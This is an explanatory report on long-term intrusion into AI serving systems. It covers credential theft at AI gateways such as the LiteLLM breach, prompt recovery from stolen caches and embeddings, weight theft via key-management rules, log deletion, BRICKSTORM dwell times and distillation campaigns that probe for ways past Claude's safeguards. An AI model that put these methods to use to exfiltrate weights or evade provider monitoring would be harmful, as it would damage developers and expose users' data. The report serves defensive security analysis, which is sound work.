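# Long-term intrusion and espionage against AI serving systems

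## What AI serving systems are made of and what lasting access means

Model serving means running a trained AI model so that users and programs can send it requests and get answers. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces and that anyone with a copy and the right hardware can run. Serving it also requires fairly ordinary computing infrastructure, including servers that pass requests along, databases, storage and logs. Some intruders who break into this infrastructure take what they find and leave, while others set up access that lasts for weeks or months. What they gain by staying depends on which part of the system they control.

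*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the company (often a cloud provider) whose machines run the model. The paper also notes that the computation needs full access to the input, the output and the weights, because techniques for computing on encrypted data were not yet mature enough for large models. The user's words and the model's weights are therefore unencrypted somewhere in the system, and an intruder who reaches that place can read them.

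### One request, from the application to the logs

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks the company's assistant whether a customer's policy covers a flooded cellar. The question passes through several components, described below, though their order varies between installations and small systems skip some of them. The assistant is an application, and an intruder inside it can read what its users type and the answers they get. The application also holds a credential (a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system), which the intruder can use to reach the next component.

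That next stop is often an AI gateway, a server that routes requests between a company's applications and model providers and stores the company's key for each provider. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has 97 million downloads a month according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. It also carries prompts and answers, controls what each employee may do, and tracks the cost. Someone in control of it could read the traffic of every application behind it and run up bills on the company's accounts. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found two flaws in LiteLLM, since repaired, that let a user with few privileges replace the administrators' credentials, make the gateway fetch and run outside code, or divert its requests to another server and collect the provider keys sent with them.

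To answer the question about the cellar, the model needs the text of the policy, which comes from a retrieval store. The store holds passages from the company's documents, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. It returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An intruder could copy the documents, or alter a passage to change the answers that draw on it. Some organisations keep only the embeddings because they assume nobody can turn them back into text.

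Embeddings can't be treated as harmless, because a thief can sometimes recover the original text from them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) assumed a thief who has stolen embeddings and can send text to the same embedding service. The thief trains one model to guess the original text and a second to correct the guess. The thief then embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and uses the second model to revise it, up to five times. With a commercial embedding model from OpenAI, this recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly (ignoring capitals and stray spaces) and 24.5% of general ones. With an older open model, the figures were 14.8% and 11.1%. These results don't carry over to a store full of contracts, because all the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, the health-related ones were questions to a chatbot rather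 than medical records, and repetitive phrasing may have helped. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on such stores, adds that the thief doesn't need to replicate the victim's whole set-up.

A workflow engine runs separate steps in order, such as finding the policy, checking the claims database and drafting a letter to the customer. Because the engine is built to run tasks on command, an intruder who can define a workflow can run code on the company's machines without defeating any other protection. Microsoft, which investigated intrusions at a gateway, a retrieval server and a workflow engine, notes that workflow engines often run close to cloud keys, database passwords and the addresses of internal services. If the engine can communicate with the software that manages containers (the packages in which programs run side by side on one server), the intruder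 may also read the credentials of neighbouring programs.

The assembled prompt, which contains the question and the policy text, then goes to the inference server, the program that loads the model and computes the answer. The insurer owns the gateway, the store and the workflow engine, but a model provider or cloud company usually owns the inference server and everything behind it, unless the insurer runs a freely available model on its own machines. A thief who breaks into the insurer's gateway gets the insurer's keys and traffic and can query the provider's model, but does not get access to the provider's weights. Press accounts of "AI breaches" often fail to distinguish between access to a customer's systems and access to the provider's.

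Many people and companies on the provider's side hold privileged positions. Cohere's *Security Model*, an AI company's description of its own encrypted service, lists the hardware supplier, the serving software, the model provider and the operator, and states that in a conventional deployment the hardware supplier can read anything in the host machine's memory. An intruder who takes over an account with that much privilege can read the same memory.

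The inference server also keeps a working cache. A language model writes its answer one word-piece at a time, and the server saves intermediate results for every earlier piece so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation at each step. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache of a long conversation or document at tens of gigabytes. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always store this cache, and move it between machines, without encryption, because encrypting so much data would slow the answers too much. The paper also shows how an attacker can recover a user's prompt from a stolen cache. The attacker runs a copy of the same model, tries likely word-pieces for the first position, keeps the one whose cache entry matches the stolen entry, and repeats this for each later position until the prompt is complete.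 This adds little for an intruder who already controls the inference server and can read prompts directly. It matters for one who has reached only the shared storage to which operators move caches when memory runs short, and who has the model's weights or can work out which public model the service uses.

The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many calculations at once. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the server copies the weights into accelerator memory once, at start-up, and they stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs. An attacker who can see only part of that memory can therefore return repeatedly and piece the fragments together, which makes lasting access valuable in itself. Confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's own administrator) gives only limited protection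 here. On the accelerators described in *CloakLM*, it restricts who may read the chip's main memory but does not encrypt the weights stored there.

Intruders also want accelerators for their computing power, and use them and the ordinary processors beside them to mine cryptocurrency. In principle, even another customer on the same chip could tamper with the system. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who induces a physical memory fault in a block of cache that many users share, which may silently change the answers they all receive. The weights and software remain unchanged, so checking them would not reveal the tampering.

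Before start-up, the weights are stored as files. RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how to protect them, puts the size of a leading model's weights in the terabytes. Training such a model takes enormous amounts of data and computing (RAND cites a reported $78 million for GPT-4), whereas a thief with the weights needs only hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND also observes that most uses of a model don't require free read access to the full weights. Very few people need to copy the weights that a server computes with.

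Careful operators encrypt the stored files and keep the key in a separate key-management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this can fail. An intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud company can locate the encrypted weights, identify the key that protects them, and edit one access rule so that the service decrypts the weights for the intruder. The intruder doesn't have to break the encryption or see the key, so the protection depends on the security of the administrator's login.

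The last component is the logs, which record who asked what, when, at what cost, and sometimes the full text of prompts and answers. Logs can accidentally contain credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's staff have seen cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, put a user's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in a response. A gateway that records responses then records a working token. Intruders also have reason to delete logs. According to LiteLLM's early account of its October 2026 break-in, the intruder used one hijacked account only to delete records of the automated jobs that had published a malicious release, which left investigators with less evidence.

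### Where credentials collect

Each system on this route has to authenticate to the next, so each stores credentials, and the gateway stores the most. Microsoft's list for the LiteLLM gateway includes the provider keys, the gateway's own master key, the substitute keys it issues to teams, and the connection string that contains its database's address and password. An attacker with a provider key can use a model at the victim's expense, while one with the database password may get the keys of every team and every provider at once. Microsoft advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", a label that administrators reserve for systems whose compromise puts most of the others at risk.

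At LiteLLM itself, an intruder used a single key to reach several of the company's internal systems, entering through an internal platform for running AI agents and not through the gateway. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's own reconstruction, describes how the intruder opened the platform with its master key and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation and had no limits on its scope. Because GitHub issues such tokens after the two-factor check, using it did not require a second proof of identity. The token gave the intruder access to every code repository. The intruder then ran automated jobs that collected the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and tokens for several other internal systems, where the intruder mainly looked for keys to AI providers.

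According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, within about four and a half hours of publishing the malicious LiteLLM release, the attacker was testing Amazon cloud credentials stolen from LiteLLM's users to see which AI models each account could reach.

### What it means to stay

Persistence is an intruder's means of keeping access after a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. The word covers several different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

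Intruders gain lasting access to a single machine by changing something on it. At the gateway Microsoft investigated, the intruders added their own login key to one of the machine's service accounts. On the retrieval server, they altered a start-up file so that hidden code loaded whenever the service started. Such changes last only as long as the disk they are stored on, so rebuilding a container from a clean image may remove them before anyone notices them.

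An intruder who uses a stolen credential may leave nothing on the machine to find. LiteLLM's master key appeared in a public repository on 27 May 2026. Staff quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, and the intruder used it on 10 October, 136 days later. Rebuilding every server in the meantime would not have kept the intruder out, because the key still worked. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a case in which someone entered a victim's systems in late 2025 with cloud keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 incident. Intruders also combine methods. The same report describes a group that used stolen remote-access credentials and a hidden program to stay in one victim's network for over two years.

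A campaign can outlast each of its footholds. If a hosting company or the police shut down the servers a group works from, the group can rent others and continue attacking the same victims or new ones. Each victim may see only a short intrusion and a successful clean-up, while the operation runs for years. Expelling the group from one company's systems doesn't stop it from attacking other companies.

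Dwell time is the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its detection. At LiteLLM it was 11 days, from the first known use of the key on 10 October to the discovery on 21 October. Staff noticed the malicious release about 80 minutes after it went out, while the key had been exposed for four and a half months before the intrusion began. Each of these figures accurately describes how fast the company reacted, so a dwell time means little unless readers know which event it is measured from.

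Exfiltration is copying data out of a victim's systems without permission. An intruder who only reads prompts on the victim's machine or uses its accelerators has not exfiltrated anything. The distinction matters to defenders because exfiltrated data has to cross the network. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so they are harder to move unnoticed than a provider key, which is a short line of text.

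Espionage against AI systems means secretly taking model weights, users' conversations, or the credentials that give access to either. Intruders can also use AI as a tool. Google Cloud describes a case, which it does not label espionage, in which attackers used a language model to automate the search for credentials as they moved from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud account. This kind of attack can target an organization that runs no AI.

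A state-linked group is a hacking group that investigators believe works for or with a government. Their attributions vary in strength. For example, Google Cloud calls one group "Iran-linked" and describes another only as having links to a group that China sponsors. It also describes financially motivated groups that stole data quietly before making money from it, so a long, quiet intrusion doesn't prove that a government is behind it.

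## Why an intruder would stay rather than steal once and leave

An intruder who stays risks detection every day, because each login and transfer gives the victim another chance to notice. Staying makes sense only if the intruder expects to gain something that isn't available yet, and that depends on the intruder's aim. Investigators have caught intruders pursuing some aims. Others are inferred from what the target would be worth to a thief, which is weaker evidence because many valuable things are never stolen.

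### What time adds to each aim

A thief needs to steal a finished model's weights only once. The copy runs as well a year later as it did on the first day, and the owner can't cancel it the way a company cancels a leaked key. The files are large and take time to move, so even a single theft may require the intruder to stay for a while. Once the thief has the whole file, further access is useful only for getting the next model. It is an inference that someone would break in and wait for that model. US officials and AI developers accuse several companies of going to great lengths to reproduce leading models, but by collecting the models' answers rather than copying the weights.

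Research secrets include training methods, code, the results of failed experiments and plans for unannounced models. A thief can learn a lot from one visit. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of how people abused its Claude models, describes a hacking group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It worked out the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers from that one kit, along with details of a product the maker had not announced. The group also exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

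That theft was observed, but the group used Claude as a tool, and its victims made drones, not language models. The value of a long stay in an AI developer's systems is an inference from how research works. Researchers produce new results every week, and an intruder who can read their messages learns which recent ideas failed, which a copy of the code may not reveal.

An intruder who wants users' prompts and documents has a stronger reason to stay, because stealing once and leaving would miss all later conversations. Spies already stay to collect ordinary messages. According to Anthropic, the same group linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts as an extra device and turned off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice while it exported their chats. The targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials.

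Conversations with AI models can be just as revealing. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic's investigators saw what those customers had typed. One request exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Another contained the full specifications of a Chinese company's flagship AI programme. In a third, a user who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one person was behaving abnormally. Nobody broke in to get this material, but an intruder at the same point on the route could have read it too. Anthropic also describes resellers of access to Claude that save their users' exchanges and sell them to AI developers. If Anthropic is right, a market for such transcripts already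 exists, but it is an inference that someone would keep up a break-in for months to supply it.

Theft of credentials that open customers' systems is well documented, and much of it is fast. Anthropic followed several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one attack, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud account in roughly three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. A thief with tokens like these can leave the first victim's systems and use them to enter the other companies' systems.

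A thief can stay away until the victim replaces the stolen key. LiteLLM's exposed master key still worked after 136 days, so whoever held it did not need to stay inside the company's network during that time. If a company replaces its keys every few days, a thief has to keep coming back for new ones and risks getting caught each time.

An intruder who wants free computing benefits only for as long as the access lasts. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to continue building an online shop for stolen payment cards. Free computing is therefore an observed aim, but this use was monitored, since Anthropic could see the traffic and later reconstructed it. An intruder who wants to avoid a provider's records and refusals needs to run a model on machines that no provider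 monitors, such as stolen weights on their own hardware or a freely available model on a victim's accelerators. That intruders want to escape monitoring is mostly an inference.

Later sabotage is the only one of these aims for which a single theft is useless. An intruder who wants to be able to corrupt a model's answers or shut down a service during a future crisis must still have access when the crisis comes. Until then the intruder needs to do very little, which makes the access harder to notice. That intruders have this aim against AI services is an inference. In the closest example in Anthropic's account, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes.

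### How quickly a stolen model ages

For a thief who wants the best available model, the strongest reason to stay is that the best model keeps changing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee describes how long each model has ranked first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year and its o1 for just over three months. Since GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

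If a thief copies the leading model at a random moment during a seven-week lead, an average of three and a half weeks of that lead remain, and the thief will spend some of that time getting the model to run. An intruder who still has access when the developer finishes its next model can copy that one too, possibly before the public knows it exists.

The seven weeks are not a direct reason to stay, though, because the index ranks models from all companies together. The figure shows how soon a stolen model stops being the best in the world. If a competitor's model takes first place, an intruder in the former leader's network is no closer to it, and the victim's own next model may still be months away.

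A model that loses first place is still nearly as good as the one that replaces it. The best model scored 122 points in March 2023 and 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores. That is a gain of about 14 points a year, or roughly two every seven weeks. Earlier scores can move by a few points whenever Epoch recalculates the index, so for some weeks it is uncertain which model led. Epoch has also changed its method since Lee's count, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records under 4 November 2026, so a new count might give a somewhat different median.

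How much a stolen model's ageing matters therefore depends on the thief's own capabilities and aims. A company at the frontier gains little from a model that is two months old. A government or company whose best model is a year behind would gain about ten months of progress from the same file. A criminal who only wants a capable model without restrictions may not care how it compares with newer ones.

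### The case for taking one copy and leaving

The longer an intruder stays, the more likely the victim is to discover it. Suppose, for illustration, that a victim has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing an intruder in any given week. The intruder then has about a 26% chance of going unnoticed for six months and about a 7% chance of lasting a year. A victim that discovers the intruder not only closes the way in but also replaces its keys, works out what the intruder took and may warn other companies. A thief who left months earlier may escape all of this, especially if the victim has since deleted the relevant logs.

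The real odds of detection vary from week to week, because a silent intruder is harder to spot than one who is copying terabytes. This supports leaving less than it might seem to, because even a thief who leaves has to copy the weights once, although an intruder who stays for each new model has to do so repeatedly.

A single stolen copy may also stay useful for longer than the ageing figures suggest. A capable developer can train the stolen model further or use it to produce training material for its own model, and could then build a successor without stealing the victim's. This is an inference, not something investigators have reported, but it weakens the idea that a thief must keep returning to stay current.

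Experienced criminals often leave quickly. One of the ShinyHunters breaches that Anthropic describes took only hours from first access to bulk theft. But extortionists are a poor guide to how spies behave, because an extortionist has to tell the victim what was stolen before getting paid.

An intruder could also leave but keep a working key, at the risk that the victim replaces it before the intruder returns.

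### Copying a model's abilities through ordinary accounts

The most serious objection to the idea that an intruder would break in to steal a model is that they may not need to. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires an account with the provider but no access to the weights. It works especially well when the answers include the reasoning behind them, so Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full.

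Distillation is a normal technique that developers also use on their own models. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission, and over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins" (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It says Chinese developers reach Claude through proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that open thousands of accounts with false identities and pass customers' requests through them.

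Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. It alleges that at the campaign's peak they sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators allegedly had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train three generations of Qwen. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

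Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, in a letter to two US senators. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026), Anthropic said in the letter that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice.

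Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers in all. It attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's daily rate was therefore more than three times Moonshot's average. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and over 400,000 in 20 days to the phone maker Xiaomi. It also alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company.

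A distiller loses far less by getting caught than an intruder does. When a provider detects a distiller, it closes some accounts, and the distiller opens others. Anthropic reports that one developer sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, and the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. An intruder who made that many failed attempts inside a company's network would probably not stay there long.

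Two days before Anthropic published its account, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (word-pieces) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

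None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (The Business Times, 2026). *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story about Anthropic's own accusations, includes no reply from the companies either. Alibaba had not answered questions about the June letter when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies in September.

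China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' accusation baseless, according to a translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers have themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) cites one American example, Elon Musk's admission under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI.

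Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, because they come from its own logs. The company also has an interest in the outcome, since in the June letter it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers and tighten their access to advanced chips. The US agencies' accusations partly support Anthropic's, since five companies appear on both lists. But the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. The broad claim that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale is well supported, but claims about which American models were used to train which Chinese ones are less secure.

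### What distillation can't obtain

Distillation is an alternative to stealing weights only when the model is on sale. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for each release before it can start copying. It may still be able to get ahead by adding research of its own to what it copies. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, overlooks that possibility when he says, in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." But someone who wants a model before its release, or one that the developer never releases, has to get it from inside the systems that hold it.

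Providers can also restrict particular abilities of the models they sell. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they judged less well protected. Someone who stole the weights would avoid any safeguard that runs as separate software on the provider's servers, and could try to train away the refusals built into the model.

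A distiller can't be sure of the quality of the answers it collects. The US agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch a suspect to a weaker model without telling them. NSA, CISA and FBI note that the Chinese companies already test answers for signs of such tampering. Even good answers yield only an imitation of the original model, though it may be convincing. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that seem to equal American ones at a fraction of the cost.

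Distillation is little or no help with the remaining aims. A model's answers may contain hints about how its developer trained it, but they don't include the training code, the failed experiments or the plans for the next model. An account holder can see only their own conversations. Transcripts from resellers reveal more, but only about people who used those resellers, so a spy who wants to read what a particular ministry or law firm asks its assistant has to get into a system that carries those requests. A customer who can only send requests also has no access to the provider's servers that could later be used for sabotage. Intruders who want secret research, other people's conversations or the option of sabotage also gain more by staying for a long time. If distillation satisfies most of those who want a released model's abilities, the intruders who still break into a provider may be the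 ones with the most reason to stay.

Distillation does not eliminate break-ins, because it creates demand for stolen credentials. According to Anthropic, the proxy services often run on keys that belong to legitimate companies. A distiller who never breaks into a network may therefore still depend on a thief who did. A company's AI gateway is an obvious target for that thief because it holds the keys to several providers.

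## How long intruders go undetected, and how that is measured

Whether a long stay benefits an intruder depends on how soon the victim notices. Mandiant, the part of Google that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, has published yearly figures on detection times for well over a decade. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, puts the median dwell time at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, meaning that half of the intrusions were detected within about two weeks. The median varies with how the victim found out.

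| How the victim found out | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools noticed | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company, told it | 34% | 11 days | 25 days |
| The attacker announced the break-in | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom, and they do so when they are ready to demand it. The seven days in those cases therefore reflect the attackers' schedule and aren't evidence that defenders were alert.

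The overall median time to detection was 416 days in 2011, when 94% of victims learned of the break-in from outsiders. Some of the improvement since then is real, because victims now find far more intrusions themselves. A change in the attackers may also explain part of it, since extortionists have no reason to hide for a year.

A median also doesn't show how long the longest intrusions go undetected. In 2025, 41.5% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated were detected within a week, but nearly 12% went undetected for more than six months and 6% for more than a year.

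Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. The median was 122 days for each group. Some summaries give one figure for the two together, but the full report also states it for the IT workers alone. The two kinds of case have little else in common, because the IT workers get their logins from the employer.

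Espionage groups made up 16% of the hacking groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives. Espionage tends to take longer to detect, so more of it can raise the overall median detection time even if victims are no slower at finding any particular kind of intruder.

The median of 122 days is the more relevant number for a spy deciding whether to stay. If victims had the same chance of detecting a spy every week, that median would mean a weekly chance of about 4%, and about one spy in eight would go undetected for a year. Some go undetected for much longer.

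### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder control a machine from outside. Mandiant had investigated these break-ins at US organisations since March 2025. The most notable targets were law firms, technology companies, providers of online software and companies that handle business processes for others. The report attributes the break-ins to hacking groups with suspected links to China. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days.

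Many companies monitor their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what programs do and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The intruders lasted so long mainly because they put BRICKSTORM on appliances that can't run EDR, such as specialised network devices. Security teams often leave these appliances out of their inventories and central logs, so they often aren't monitored by other means either.

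The intruders often moved from the appliances to VMware vCenter and ESXi, which run and manage many virtual machines on shared hardware. In at least two cases, they used vCenter to copy whole virtual machines that held the organisation's credentials. The originals probably had security software, but it never ran in the copies because the intruders could read the files without switching the copies on.

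The intruders also logged in with genuine credentials, and Yoder and colleagues never saw them use the same control address for two victims, so a list of addresses from one victim didn't help the next. After one victim began investigating them, they installed a copy of BRICKSTORM that would not contact its operators until a set date months later. They often sought the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and people working on matters of interest to the Chinese government. In several cases they also downloaded the victim's source code.

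*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, attributes the malware's use to Chinese state-sponsored hackers and reports that most victims were in government and information technology. The Record's *CISA, NSA warn of China’s BRICKSTORM malware after incident response efforts* reports that the campaign affected governments in several countries, though CISA officials would not say explicitly whether US federal agencies were among the victims.

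CISA investigated one of these break-ins. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a hidden access program on the victim's web server, and the same day they copied a database of the organisation's accounts. By the next day they had reached its internal network. They kept their access for at least 510 days, until 3 September 2025 or later. They had most of the credentials CISA describes at the very start, so detection in two weeks, the typical time in Mandiant's figures, would have been too late to protect those credentials.

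The 393 days for BRICKSTORM is a mean, so it can't be compared directly with the 14 and 122 days, which are medians. A few intrusions that last for years raise a mean far more than a median. If victims found BRICKSTORM at a steady rate, a mean of 393 days would correspond to a median of about 270. That conversion is rough, but the result is still more than twice the 122-day median for espionage in general.

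### When an intrusion starts and ends

To calculate a dwell time, investigators need to know when the intruder got in, and in long intrusions they often don't. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time someone discovers a 393-day intrusion, the record of the break-in has usually been deleted.

Investigators then look for traces that last longer. Windows servers keep a separate record of connections that often goes back much further than their ordinary logs. Yoder and colleagues report several cases in which investigators found BRICKSTORM only in old backups, because the intruders had already removed it from the victim's machines. The intruder may have arrived before the earliest surviving trace. CISA doesn't know how or when the access program got onto the web server in its 510-day case, so that figure is a minimum.

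Some intruders destroy the evidence deliberately. Mandiant describes a suspected state-sponsored group that deleted login records, changed the dates on files it had altered and ran its malware only in memory. The group stayed undetected for several years.

A bad start date can also make an intrusion look longer than it was. In 2026, the security company Symantec found Daxin, a hidden program it had first described four years earlier, on a machine at a manufacturer in Taiwan. The Hacker News' *Daxin Resurfaces in Taiwan Alongside Stupig Pre-Login SYSTEM Backdoor* (2026) reports a suspicion that it had gone unnoticed for 13 years, based on a timestamp inside the program from early 2013. If genuine, the timestamp shows when someone built the program, not when someone installed it. The machine had sent no monitoring data before 12 May 2026, and nobody has established when the intruders got in,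 so they could have been there for 13 years or for a far shorter time.

People also confuse the time an intruder spends inside one victim with the time an attack method goes unnoticed. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a group that uses BRICKSTORM had exploited a then-unknown flaw in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. The flaw went unreported for at least a year and a half, but the intruders could have been inside any one victim for all of that time or for a few weeks. *China-linked hackers exploited Dell zero-day since 2024 (CVE-2026-22769)* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that investigators could not determine how the group first entered the affected networks.

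The end date can be just as hard to set, because intruders may return after they are detected, and a dwell time that ends at the first detection leaves out the return. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Volexity discovered another BRICKSTORM intrusion in September 2025, on a file-storage system. According to SecuriTricks' *VerdantBamboo* (2026), a summary of Volexity's findings, the intruders had compromised the victim and its IT contractor over 18 months, and they got back in with stolen firewall credentials after the clean-up.

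### The intrusions nobody has found

All of these figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose ten intruders break into ten companies on 1 January. Six of the companies find the intruder, on days 5, 10, 14, 20, 60 and 120, and the other four still haven't noticed a year later. An investigator who knows only about the six will report a median of 17 days, halfway between 14 and 20. The median for all ten is 90 days, halfway between 60 and 120, and it stays the same however far past 120 days the other four intrusions last.

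Counting only discovered intrusions distorts the mean even more. The six discovered intrusions lasted 38 days on average, but the average for all ten is at least 169 days and will keep rising while the other four remain undetected.

This example is somewhat unfair to Mandiant, which counts the intrusions it identifies in a given year, including old ones. Suppose the same ten break-ins happen every January, and victims find the slowest four after 400 days. Each year's figures then include six recent intrusions and four from the year before. Those four replace the ones not yet found, so the median is correct, at 90 days.

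They do so fully only if victims eventually find every intrusion and the number of intrusions stays the same. If intrusions double, this year's figures include twelve quick discoveries but only four slow ones from the smaller group a year earlier, and the median falls to 40 days although victims are no better at finding intruders. If nobody ever finds the four slow intrusions, the median stays at 17 days.

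Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, but they can correct for it because they know how many there are. Nobody knows how many intrusions remain undetected, but we can calculate how a given number would change the median. Of every 100 intrusions in Mandiant's figures for 2025, about 62 were discovered within 30 days. If there were another 25 that nobody had found, all more than a month old, the median for all 125 would be just over 30 days, more than double the published median.

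When Google published the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM intrusions in September 2025, it warned that companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years, Gizmodo reported. The average leaves out intrusions that nobody had found by then, and including any that had already lasted more than 393 days would raise it.

Many of the shortest intrusions are probably missing from the data too, because a company that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant. It therefore isn't clear that the 14-day figure for all intrusions is too low. The 122-day figure for espionage probably is, because spies try to stay hidden and those who succeed are missing from the data.

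### Figures for AI systems

Mandiant doesn't report a separate dwell time for AI companies. It groups victims by industry, and AI companies have no category of their own, though high tech had the largest share of its 2025 investigations, at 17%. *M-Trends 2026*, Google's summary of the findings (Kutscher, 2026), discusses AI only as a tool for attackers and defenders and as a target of distillation. Google's and CISA's accounts of BRICKSTORM don't single out AI systems either.

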